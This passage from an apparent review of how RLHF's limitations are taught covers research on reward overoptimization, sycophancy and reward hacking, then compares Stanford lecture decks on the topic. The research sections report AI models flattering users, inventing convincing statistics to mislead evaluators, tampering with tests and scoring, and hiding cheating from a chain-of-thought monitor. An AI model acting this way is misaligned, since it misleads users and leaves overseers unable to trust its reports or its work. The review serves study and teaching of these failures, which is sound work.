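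Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways a proxy can fail. If the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing lucky noise. When the noise varies as much as quality does, true quality rises only half as fast as the score. Because quality still rises, noise alone cannot explain a quality curve that turns down. To explain the downturn, Gao and colleagues point mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in every training comparison, the reward model may score length itself, and the language model will keep writing longer answers after the extra words stop helping. They had seen this happen in other InstructGPT experiments.

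Developers use the KL penalty to guard against this. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made the model stop sooner on the same curve, as early stopping would. For a given distance, the penalized model got a higher score from the small reward model but no measurable improvement in the gold score. To stop at the right place, a developer has to know where the gold score peaks, and outside an experiment like this one, they can learn that only from fresh human judgments. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

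Distance is also a poor measure of harm because, as Gao and colleagues note, a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter a model's behavior within a tight KL budget. By their analysis, collecting new comparisons during training does help. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.36 to about 2.30. They had not tested this prediction, and the formula has to fail for large $k$.

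Their gold model was also an imperfect substitute for human labelers. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted, and the experiments could not show that error because they treated the gold model's judgments as correct by definition. The models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers advise caution about extrapolating their curves to systems that could.

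### DPO and the price of more data

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO-style methods also overoptimize, even though these methods train no separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments of the models' answers as its measure of true quality. Win rates followed the same $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning. The evidence for that exact formula is weaker than the evidence that win rates rise and then fall, because a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

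Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of possible answers varies like draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, which grows very slowly. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only some fraction $p$ of them are relevant to any one prompt. If $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, the gain over the starting model can be no larger than

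$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model, against 0.571 for a straight line in $M$), although a fit to $\log M$ did almost as well for that model. The two formulas were easier to tell apart with the larger reward models. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, collecting 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only a little over a third. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human labelers, or with a model that trains against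 the reward model rather than one whose existing answers they select or reweight.

### Sycophancy

An overoptimized answer may be bad in ways any reader would notice. Sycophancy is harder to spot because users are often pleased with flattering answers.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the study lecturers are most likely to come across, tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The researchers asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the work. All the assistants praised the same passage more when the user claimed to like it. The researchers also asked factual questions and replied to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. When a user suggested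 a wrong answer in advance, while saying they were not sure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. In a fourth test, users credited famous poems to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model built on those features predicted the labelers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer labelers preferred. No single feature shifted the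 odds by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. Labelers favored agreement only slightly, but optimization can enlarge a small bias.

The researchers also wrote replies to 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the user's mistake higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It did better when the correction came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was hard because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. However, the crowdworkers had no stake in the misconceptions, and a user who believes one might well judge less fairly.

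This supports the usual account, in which people like agreement, the reward model learns this preference, and RLHF amplifies it. But in the next experiment, choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, flattering feedback and deference over the poems increased, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and instruction tuning probably also contribute to sycophancy.

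A much more public example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

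Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy before deployment, and it released the update. Tests of whether users like a model will tend to pass a sycophantic one. OpenAI made its model worse by optimizing for users' approval, but the case does not show that ordinary RLHF produces sycophancy, since the company's older reward signal had apparently restrained it.

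Researchers disagree about how to measure sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five definitions used to measure it in the literature, and no research that evaluated how people perceive the answers. Some of the disagreement over the role of RLHF arises because studies measure different things and call them all sycophancy.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two forms of sycophancy. It compares 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models through instruction tuning and DPO to release, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In the other, the user objects after the model has answered.

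Models deferred to claims in the prompt even before post-training. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's opinion than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong, and post-training almost always preserved that order. Faced with objections like those Sharma and colleagues used, however, base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base. Even on the fifth of questions where they were most confident, post-trained models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

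This sycophancy seems to begin too early in training for RLHF alone to explain it. Among the Tülu 3 models, the version with only instruction tuning was the most sycophantic, and DPO reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 models, sycophancy grew at every stage. A lecturer who says that preference training causes sycophancy is therefore claiming too much. These results better support the claim that post-training can add a new kind of it.

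Yao and colleagues also show that counting how often a model changes its answer, a common measure, can be misleading. Suppose a base model favors the right answer over a wrong one by 2 units of log-odds, about 7 to 1, and a user's suggestion reduces that lead by 3. The model changes its answer. If post-training has raised the lead to 6 units, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Counting changed answers would make the model seem more independent after post-training, when it had only become more confident, including when it was wrong. The paper's main experiments measured the probabilities of single answer letters in small models and allowed only one objection, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or models that reason before answering.

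### Wrong answers that convince people

Gao and colleagues treated the labeler as infallible. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how RLHF affects the labeler's judgment. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles.

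The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two different reward models. One was trained on careful judgments of answers to the same type of question, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers based the reward on how their evaluators tested programs, typically with two or three easy tests each. They rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They did not design any of these rewards to encourage deception.

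People then judged the output from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers worked on the questions, and 10 students with programming experience worked on the code. Both groups earned extra pay for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per item, and programmers had ten.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
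|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for the same question type | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. With the first reward model, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

This happened because the output itself had become harder to judge, not because the evaluators were lazy. The programmers spent slightly longer on the code written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote a few more tests. The original question-answering model had often made up irrelevant evidence or started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF it made up plausible statistics and argued consistently. The wrong programs had become more tangled, with fewer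 helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF, yet it passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

The obvious objection to these results is the three-minute limit. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument, and a persuasive wrong argument was bound to do well. Wen and colleagues accept that evaluators with different abilities might give different results. But visitors to sites like Chatbot Arena often spend about a minute on a comparison, and developers train on those comparisons. The programming result comes from only ten students and just reaches conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.049$). The two reading results are stronger.

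In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues used the true measure of correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from the gap between the original reward and actual correctness. They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught faulty code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models. A safeguard tested on deliberate deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

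### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards, such as unit tests, remove the learned reward model and the labeler's taste, but not the gap between what the developer wants and what the check detects. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used this kind of reward, with an average of about 34 tests per puzzle. The model learned to program better when it was rewarded for passing all the tests, but rewarding it for passing the easiest two taught it to pass easy tests.

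In 2025, laboratories reported the same failure in much more capable models. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, describes two tricks that a frontier reasoning model learned while training on coding tasks. The model could end the program before all the tests had run, in a way that the system recorded as success, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. A second model caught much of this by reading the written reasoning, in which the first model often stated its plan openly. When the researchers penalized such reasoning during training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

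METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found similar behavior. Its June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a second, broader set. One likely reason for the difference is that the model could see the scoring code on the research tasks. Because these were evaluations, they don't show which part of o3's training produced this behavior.

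*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examines further consequences of reward hacking. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, where the tricks worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and, in some tests, sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent on longer tasks. Because the researchers told the model about the tricks and chose environments where they would work, the study shows what reward hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often this happens.

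How hard verifiable rewards are to hack thus depends on the check. When a math problem has one known numerical answer, a model can do little to cheat except reach the right number by bad reasoning. A coding agent has many more ways to cheat if it can edit files, see the tests and control the process that runs them. Developers can fix flaws in a check more easily than flaws in a labeler's judgment, but they have to find them first.

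### Which problems belong to RLHF itself

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the broadest list of RLHF's faults in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They classify 13 problems as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that they can be eased but not overcome without switching to a different method. They admit that the distinction is not sharp.

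| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative or biased labelers, deliberate sabotage of the data, careless mistakes, missing information, skewed prompts | Tasks too hard for people to judge, labelers who can be misled, the cost of good feedback, the limits of each type of feedback |
| Reward model | Checking the reward model is expensive | One person's values don't fit a reward function, nor do a whole society's; reward models generalize badly; optimizing a proxy leads to reward hacking |
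| Training the language model | Unstable training, vulnerability to adversarial prompts, biases from the base model, less varied output | Bad behavior in new situations even after perfect rewards, incentives to seek power |
| Training both together | Shifting data, and the choice of when to collect fresh labels | None |

Comparisons record which answer won but not by how much, so a reward model can learn to prefer answers that the labeler values less on average. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to the labeler. Another kind is worth 10, but the labeler recognizes its value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it 0. The second kind averages 4 by the labeler's own scores, but the first wins 60% of direct comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the first.

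A well-known robotics experiment shows how missing information can mislead human evaluators. Researchers trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, with people judging it from flat video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable, since a developer can add a second camera. They consider it a fundamental problem that people cannot judge some tasks well, and cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

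Casper and colleagues discuss sycophancy both under labelers' biases, which they consider tractable, and under the problem that labelers can be misled, which they call fundamental. Later evidence fits this split. OpenAI could withdraw an update that leaned too heavily on thumbs-up ratings. But the 45% figure for hard misconceptions would probably not fall much if OpenAI or Anthropic hired more crowdworkers of the same sort, because those workers also became less reliable as the questions got harder.

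In 2023, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy. Yao and colleagues have since traced part of the sycophancy to instruction tuning and part to the base model. The claim that people can be misled rested in 2023 largely on argument and scattered observations of confident errors, but Wen and colleagues have now tested it in a controlled experiment. Verifiable rewards have replaced human judges where a program can check the work. This eases the problem of judging hard tasks in mathematics and some programming, but the problem of optimizing an imperfect proxy remains. Aouad and colleagues have roughly estimated the cost of good feedback, and their estimate is discouraging.

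Progress on other limits has been slower. RLHF as usually practiced still fits one reward function to many people, so when groups want different things, it favors the majority's preferences. A larger reward model would only learn those preferences more accurately.

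## Stanford's CS224N lecture from 2023 to 2026 and the courses that reused it

CS224N, Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning, is Stanford's introduction to modern NLP. Stanford posts the slides online, and teachers elsewhere reuse them. At least three people have given its lecture on instruction tuning and RLHF since 2023. Jesse Mu wrote the 2023 deck, *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and RLHF*, as a PhD student in Stanford's NLP group. The 2024 deck, Archit Sharma's *Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, credits Mu's slides on its title page. Sharma had co-written the DPO paper a year earlier. The 2026 deck, by Yang, contains passages of Mu's that Sharma had cut, so it is based at least partly on the 2023 version.

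Inherited slides are an uneven record of lecturers' choices. A line may survive only because nobody looked at it. For example, a deck that Sharma used in 2025 for another course still predicts how the slides will look by "the next lecture (2024)". But a line disappears only if somebody deletes it or rebuilds the slide without it.

### Four slides on limits, then three

All three CS224N decks have a series of slides headed "Limitations of RL + Reward Modeling", each repeating the one before and adding a point. Mu's deck has four. The first says that human preferences are unreliable and reward hacking is common, and links to OpenAI's article on faulty reward functions. The second adds that training rewards chatbots for seeming authoritative and helpful whether or not they are right, so they make up facts. It links to February 2023 news stories, one about an error by Google's chatbot Bard. The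 third adds that models of human preferences are even less reliable than the preferences themselves, and reprints the RLHF reward formula beside a plot from Stiennon and colleagues labeled "Reward model over-optimization". The fourth adds "There is a real concern of AI mis(alignment)!" and links to a December 2022 post by Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist.

Sharma repeated all four word for word in 2024. Yang's January 2026 deck has the first three but not the warning about misalignment, and then returns to the lecture plan to begin the part on DPO. Stanford also ran the course in winter 2025, so the warning could have been dropped in either the 2025 or the 2026 edition.

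The slides on limits make up four or five percent of the deck every year, and their evidence has hardly changed. Mu had warned students that by the next year's lecture the slides might "look completely different", and the slides on methods did change a good deal. Yang's slides on methods include DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. But the 2026 slides on limits still rely on the 2020 plot, the Bard story and the old OpenAI article. They cite none of the later work, such as the scaling laws for overoptimization, the study of sycophancy or the experiment in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

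The decks also differ in how they introduce the KL penalty. Mu's slide accurately describes it as keeping the model from diverging too far from the pretrained one, but gives no reason for doing so. Sharma first shows the objective without the penalty, asks the class whether they see a problem, and answers that learned rewards are imperfect. Yang's slide uses Mu's version. The 2026 lecture doesn't explain the penalty's purpose until 16 slides later, when the formula reappears beside the overoptimization plot.

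### What Mu told the class

In the 2023 slides, the OpenAI article is a bare link, but a machine transcript of the lecture, Mu (2023), *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes Mu's explanation of it. Mu said that OpenAI had trained an agent to race boats and rewarded it for its score in the game, though the developers wanted it to finish ahead of the others. The agent found that it could collect bonus items over and over in the middle of the course, and it ran up an enormous score while crashing into things with its boat on fire. Mu called this a salient example of AI misalignment.

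He then answered the objection that the developers had simply picked a bad reward. He argued that it was even more naive to think a single number could capture all human preferences. He added that the made-up facts in current chatbots might be an early case of the same failure. He also explained the two curves in the overoptimization plot, which the slide's text leaves unexplained. As training goes on, the reward model predicts that people will love the summaries more and more, but real people's preferences rise, peak and then "crater".

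On the last slide, Mu retold Liang's post, saying that RLHF is the main tool available for alignment, that reward hacking happens often, and that people are not very good at supervising rewards. The likely result is agents that seem to be doing the right thing but are wrong in subtle ways. This argument concerns an open alignment problem because the supervisor cannot see the errors. Mu added that current chatbots already showed examples, and repeated a Twitter joke that RLHF is the "third worst way" to align an AI, after prompting and instruction tuning. The slides contain only an exclamation and a link in place of this reasoning.

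Some of the added material came from students' questions. One student asked what happens when labelers disagree about which summary is best. Mu acknowledged the problem and hoped that this kind of noise would average out with enough data. More data does average out random disagreement, but not a bias that most labelers share, such as the slight preference for agreement that the sycophancy study found. Another student asked how developers could guard against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its training should prevent. Mu compared this to computer security, where attackers can always come up with something new, and called it a deep problem to which he had no clear answer.

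Mu also expressed more worry about feedback from AI systems in his lecture than in his slides. The slides introduce Constitutional AI as a way to reduce the need for human data, using an example in which an assistant first helps with a request to hack into a neighbor's wifi and then, after a critique, refuses. He told the class that every alignment problem he had mentioned gets compounded "like 40,000 times" when models judge models, and that nobody understood how safe the approach was.

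The transcript also contains a small example that explains why the reward matters so much. The basic reinforcement learning rule in the lecture, called REINFORCE, estimates how to change the model from samples $s$ of its own output:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s)\big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the sample more likely, and the reward $R(s)$ sets how far to move in that direction. Mu asked the class to imagine a reward of 1 for any sentence containing the word "cat" and 0 otherwise. Samples without the word then have no effect, and the rule reduces to ordinary training on sentences that contain it. The formula has no term for what the developer meant by the reward, so training passes any flaw in the reward on to the model.

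Mu's whole passage on limits comes to roughly 800 words, about five minutes at an ordinary lecturing pace.

### The 2026 lecture, minute by minute

Yang's second slide divides the 75 minutes.

| Part of the lecture | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 15 |
| RLHF | 20 |
| InstructGPT and ChatGPT | 5 |
| Limits of reinforcement learning and reward modeling | 5 |
| DPO | 25 |
| Human preference data, and human against AI feedback | 5 |

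The 2026 plan gives DPO a third of the lecture, five times as long as the limits. The time for limits is still about the five minutes Mu took in 2023 to cover reward hacking, overoptimization and Liang's argument. A lecturer could fit the misalignment argument into that time, and Yang may have done so aloud. The plan is better evidence about priorities, since DPO, which did not exist when Mu gave his lecture, now has more time than any other topic.

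The order of the parts probably matters more than the time spent on each. In 2024 Sharma taught DPO first and the limits afterwards, so students already knew both methods when they heard that human preferences are unreliable. In 2026 the limits come before DPO, and the next part opens with a slide titled "RL (PPO) can be quite complex!!!" The slide lists problems with reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of computation, is slow to sample and is sensitive to its settings. DPO eases all of these problems, but it still learns from unreliable preferences and can still overoptimize. A student who hears a list of problems followed by a new method could easily conclude that the method solves them all.

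Yang also added a slide on PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated model to its probability before the update, and let $A$ be how much better than expected the answer scored. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio within a narrow band. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the value on the slide, and $A$ is 2. Making the answer 10% more likely yields 2.2 and making it 20% more likely yields 2.4. Making it 50% more likely still yields 2.4, so the model gains nothing from a bigger jump.

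According to the slide, the clip is needed because plain REINFORCE is unstable and wastes samples. The clip limits only how much each update can change the model. After 20 updates at the maximum of 20% each, the answer would be about 38 times as likely as at the start ($1.2^{20} \approx 38$). Only the KL penalty grows with the total distance from the starting model, and overoptimization depends on that distance. A student could mistake the clip for a second safeguard against a flawed reward model, since both restrict how the model changes.

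The other material that is new since 2023 concerns the people who supply the labels. By 2024, Sharma had added a slide on how companies often get RLHF labels from low-wage workers overseas. He had also added one on how annotators' biases can creep into the model, with a chart from OpinionQA, a test that compares models' opinions with those in public surveys. Yang's deck adds a third, titled "Preference tuning might produce unintended impact", which presents an experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2024). In the experiment, an assistant is asked where it is from and names a country. The researchers change the country and record the score from the reward model Starling 7B. Nobody trained the reward model to rank countries, so any difference between the scores is an unintended result of its training.

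The slide only partly replaces the lost warning about misalignment. Unlike Liang's post, it gives students a concrete example of a reward model with preferences its designers never intended. It does not cover the consequences of using such a reward model to train a system that people cannot supervise well.

### The rest of the course

Stanford's winter 2026 schedule lists five suggested readings for the post-training lecture on 29 January: OpenAI's blog post on InstructGPT, two papers on instruction tuning, one on simulating human feedback, and the DPO paper. None is mainly about the methods' limits, but one lecture cannot show what the whole course covers. The schedule also has a full lecture called "Social and Broader Impacts of NLP (Risks)" on 26 February and one on open questions in NLP on 10 March.

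Stanford thus kept risk in the course and expanded it from a bullet point to a full lecture. The lecture's title would fit either bias, labor and misuse or systems that escape supervision, and the schedule lists no readings that would show which it covers. Students who learn in January that RLHF makes models follow user intent have to connect it to risk themselves in late February. On 5 March they also heard from John Schulman, who co-wrote the study that measured overoptimization, but the title of his talk, "Tinker and LoRA Without Regret", suggests it was about practical fine-tuning.

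The course already covered AI risks in a separate lecture in 2024. Christopher Manning's closing lecture that spring, *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy* (2024), has "The future risks of AI in the world" as the last of its six items and lists "Responsible NLP" among the course's major ideas. The RLHF lecture that year still included the warning about misalignment. Having a separate lecture on risks may therefore be one reason for cutting the line, but it is not enough on its own to explain the cut.

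### Two related Stanford courses

Sharma later taught much of the same material as a guest in CS224R, Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning. His 2025 deck, *RL for LLMs*, keeps all four slides on limits, including the warning about misalignment. On the last one, he replaced the link to Liang's post with a link to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update from a few weeks earlier, in which a bad reward had made the model sycophantic. The opening slide on the growth of models also links to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published that spring.

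A year later the line was gone from this course too. In Sharma's *The Post-Training Frontier* (2026), the heading "Limitations of RL + Reward Modeling" has become "Learned rewards can be unreliable". The overoptimization plot is still there, followed by the remedy "Train on verifiable rewards!" Sharma writes that mathematics, code and science problems have solutions a program can verify, that such problems are "Not easy to hack", and that the method led to reasoning models. He adds that not everything can be made verifiable.

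The slide's claim about hacking is too strong for code, since by 2026 OpenAI and METR had both reported models that tampered with their tests or scoring. The qualification that follows covers only tasks with no check at all, such as judging an essay. A student would learn that verifiable rewards don't work for every task, but not that models can cheat the checks.

On the next slide, titled "Model behavior is hard to control", Sharma writes that language models produce too many emojis and "Can become overly sycophantic", and that balancing many reward functions is difficult. The 2026 deck is the first of the Stanford decks to mention sycophancy in its own text, though it gives no mechanism or measurement. Sharma offers AI feedback as a way to get more precise rewards, again using the wifi example. He treats misbehavior as a control problem that better rewards can reduce, whereas the 2025 deck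 ended on a concern.

Students may have heard more than the 2026 deck shows. Shurui Liu's notes, *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, follow its headings but list the failures more fully. Liu writes that the KL term stops the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, that preference training can amplify evaluators' blind spots, and that a model can learn to agree with the user or put politeness ahead of truthfulness. Liu is more careful than the slide about verifiable rewards, claiming only that they can give "sharper reward signals" than human preference labels and that safety in unclear situations will still need another form of supervision. The notes could reflect Sharma's speech or Liu's own reading, so they are weaker evidence than the transcript of Mu's lecture.

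Yang's other deck on the subject, *Learning from Human Feedback*, is undated and was made for CS329X, a course on human-centered NLP. It credits Mu's 2023 slides and a blog post by Nathan Lambert. It motivates RLHF by the difficulty of writing a loss function for "What is safe?", "What is ethical?" and "What is socially acceptable?" This is close to the reasoning in the first human-feedback papers, which was that no one could write down the reward. The CS224N deck instead gives user intent as the reason for RLHF.

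This deck includes only the first two of Mu's four points on limits, which are reward hacking and made-up facts. It mentions overoptimization earlier, in a line explaining that the KL penalty keeps the model from producing gibberish that the reward model scores highly. After the borrowed slides, Yang asks what else could go wrong, and lists who gives the feedback, whose values it represents and how culture enters. Yang had already rebuilt Mu's slides once without the misalignment line, so the 2026 omission in CS224N may reflect Yang's own view of which limits matter most, with less weight on supervision and more on representation. Only two decks support this interpretation.

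### The five marks

| Deck | Reason for the methods | Harmful output | Overoptimization | Sycophancy | Open alignment problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS224N 2023, Mu | Explained, narrow sense | Explained, by one example | Explained | Absent | Named |
| CS224N 2024, Sharma | Explained, narrow sense | Explained, by one example | Explained | Absent | Named |
| CS224N 2026, Yang | Explained, narrow sense | Absent | Explained | Absent | Absent |
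| CS224R 2025, Sharma | Explained, narrow sense | Explained, by one example | Explained | Named, in a link | Named |
| CS224R 2026, Sharma | Explained, narrow sense | Explained, by one example | Explained | Named | Named |
| CS329X, undated, Yang | Explained, broad sense | Named | Explained, in one line | Absent | Named |

All the CS224N decks motivate the methods well, explaining why next-token prediction produces a poor assistant and why written answers are an imperfect target. They use "alignment" to mean that the model does what the user wants. In the 2026 text, the word and its related forms appear in only three places, twice in a repeated sentence about user intent and once in the title of a paper on instruction tuning with few examples.

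Harmful output is marked "absent" for 2026 because of a small change. The earlier decks cite the Constitutional AI paper and print the wifi example, in which a model helps with a crime and then declines to. Yang's deck cites the paper but omits the example, and its text does not contain the words "safety", "harmful" or "toxic". The lecture may still have covered toxicity in the five minutes on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, a natural place to mention it, since three of those slides have only a title in their text and could include a relevant chart or sample output.

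The last column needed the most judgment. Yang's 2026 deck ends with a remark, inherited from Mu, that RLHF may be unable to solve some limits of large models. Those limits are size and hallucination, and neither concerns whether a model's goals are right, though a lenient grader could count hallucination and write "named". The slides on annotators are also borderline. Casper and colleagues list a society's differing values among RLHF's fundamental problems, but not biased labelers, so CS329X is graded "named" for asking whose values the feedback represents, and the warning about annotator bias does not count. Sharma's 2026 deck passes because of the remark that model behavior is hard to control, but only weakly, since his examples are emojis and politeness.

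By the same standard, counting what was said in the 2023 lecture as well as the slides changes one grade. Open alignment problems move from "named" to "explained", because Mu retold Liang's argument for why supervision can fail without anyone noticing. Sycophancy is absent even from the transcript. The closest Mu comes is complaining that chatbots want to seem helpful, which is about sounding right rather than agreeing.

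Between 2023 and 2026, the CS224N lecture became weaker on two of the five marks and stronger on none. It added slides on annotators' pay and on bias, which matter to alignment in the broad sense but are mostly outside the five marks.

### What survived the copying

Teachers at other universities soon reused these decks. A course at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic used Mu's in autumn 2023, and Robert Lakatos hosts Sharma's 2024 deck on his course site. These copies and the versions used at Stanford show which of Mu's four points on limits were kept.

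| Version | Reward hacking | Made-up facts | Overoptimization plot | Misalignment warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masaryk, autumn 2023 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Lakatos's site, 2024 deck | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| CS329X, undated | Kept | Kept | Cut | Cut |
| CS224R 2025 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, with a new link |
| CS224R 2026 | Kept | Cut | Kept | Cut |
| CS224N 2026 | Kept | Kept | Kept | Cut |

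The Masaryk copy lacks seven of Mu's slides: one right after the title page, two from the derivation of REINFORCE and four at the end of the part on prompting. It keeps the slides on limits, so the Czech students were given the warning about misalignment but not the step that turns a reward into a change in the model. Copying whole decks preserves the limits slides well, and the cuts to them came when Stanford's own lecturers rewrote the material.

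At Linköping University in Sweden, the copying was more selective. Heintz (2025) and Heintz (2026), two decks titled *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, both include CS224N's slide "Language modeling ≠ assisting users", with its sentence about user intent. Heintz credits his slides to colleagues at Linköping, Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon, not Stanford, so the slide may have reached him indirectly. Where CS224N has "Finetuning to the rescue!", his version has a note that a base model completes text instead of following instructions, labeled as the motivation for instruction tuning. This is a plainer claim and does not suggest that fine-tuning fully solves the problem. Heintz (2026) also describes preference training as a way to push "general answer quality and safety", while Yang's deck for the same year does not mention safety as a purpose.

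Other teachers combine Stanford's material with a textbook. One undergraduate course in spring 2026 adapted Stanford's slides on what language models can do, but based its account of post-training on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook and defined alignment as getting models to do "what we want them to do". UNC Charlotte's post-training deck ends with a reading list of the same textbook's chapter on post-training, the DPO paper and two guides to reinforcement learning. The four slides just before that list are all titled "Is Post-Training Really Needed?"

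## Lectures in general NLP and deep learning courses

Many students meet RLHF only in a survey course, which gives it one or two lectures a term. The CS224N decks come from one such lecture over three years. Lecturers in other survey courses differ in how they treat the same material at about the same time.

Web searches for slides on post-training, RLHF and alignment turned up ten sets from nine American courses. CS685 at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst appears twice because two lecturers taught it in 2025. Eight of the ten sets date from 2025 or 2026.

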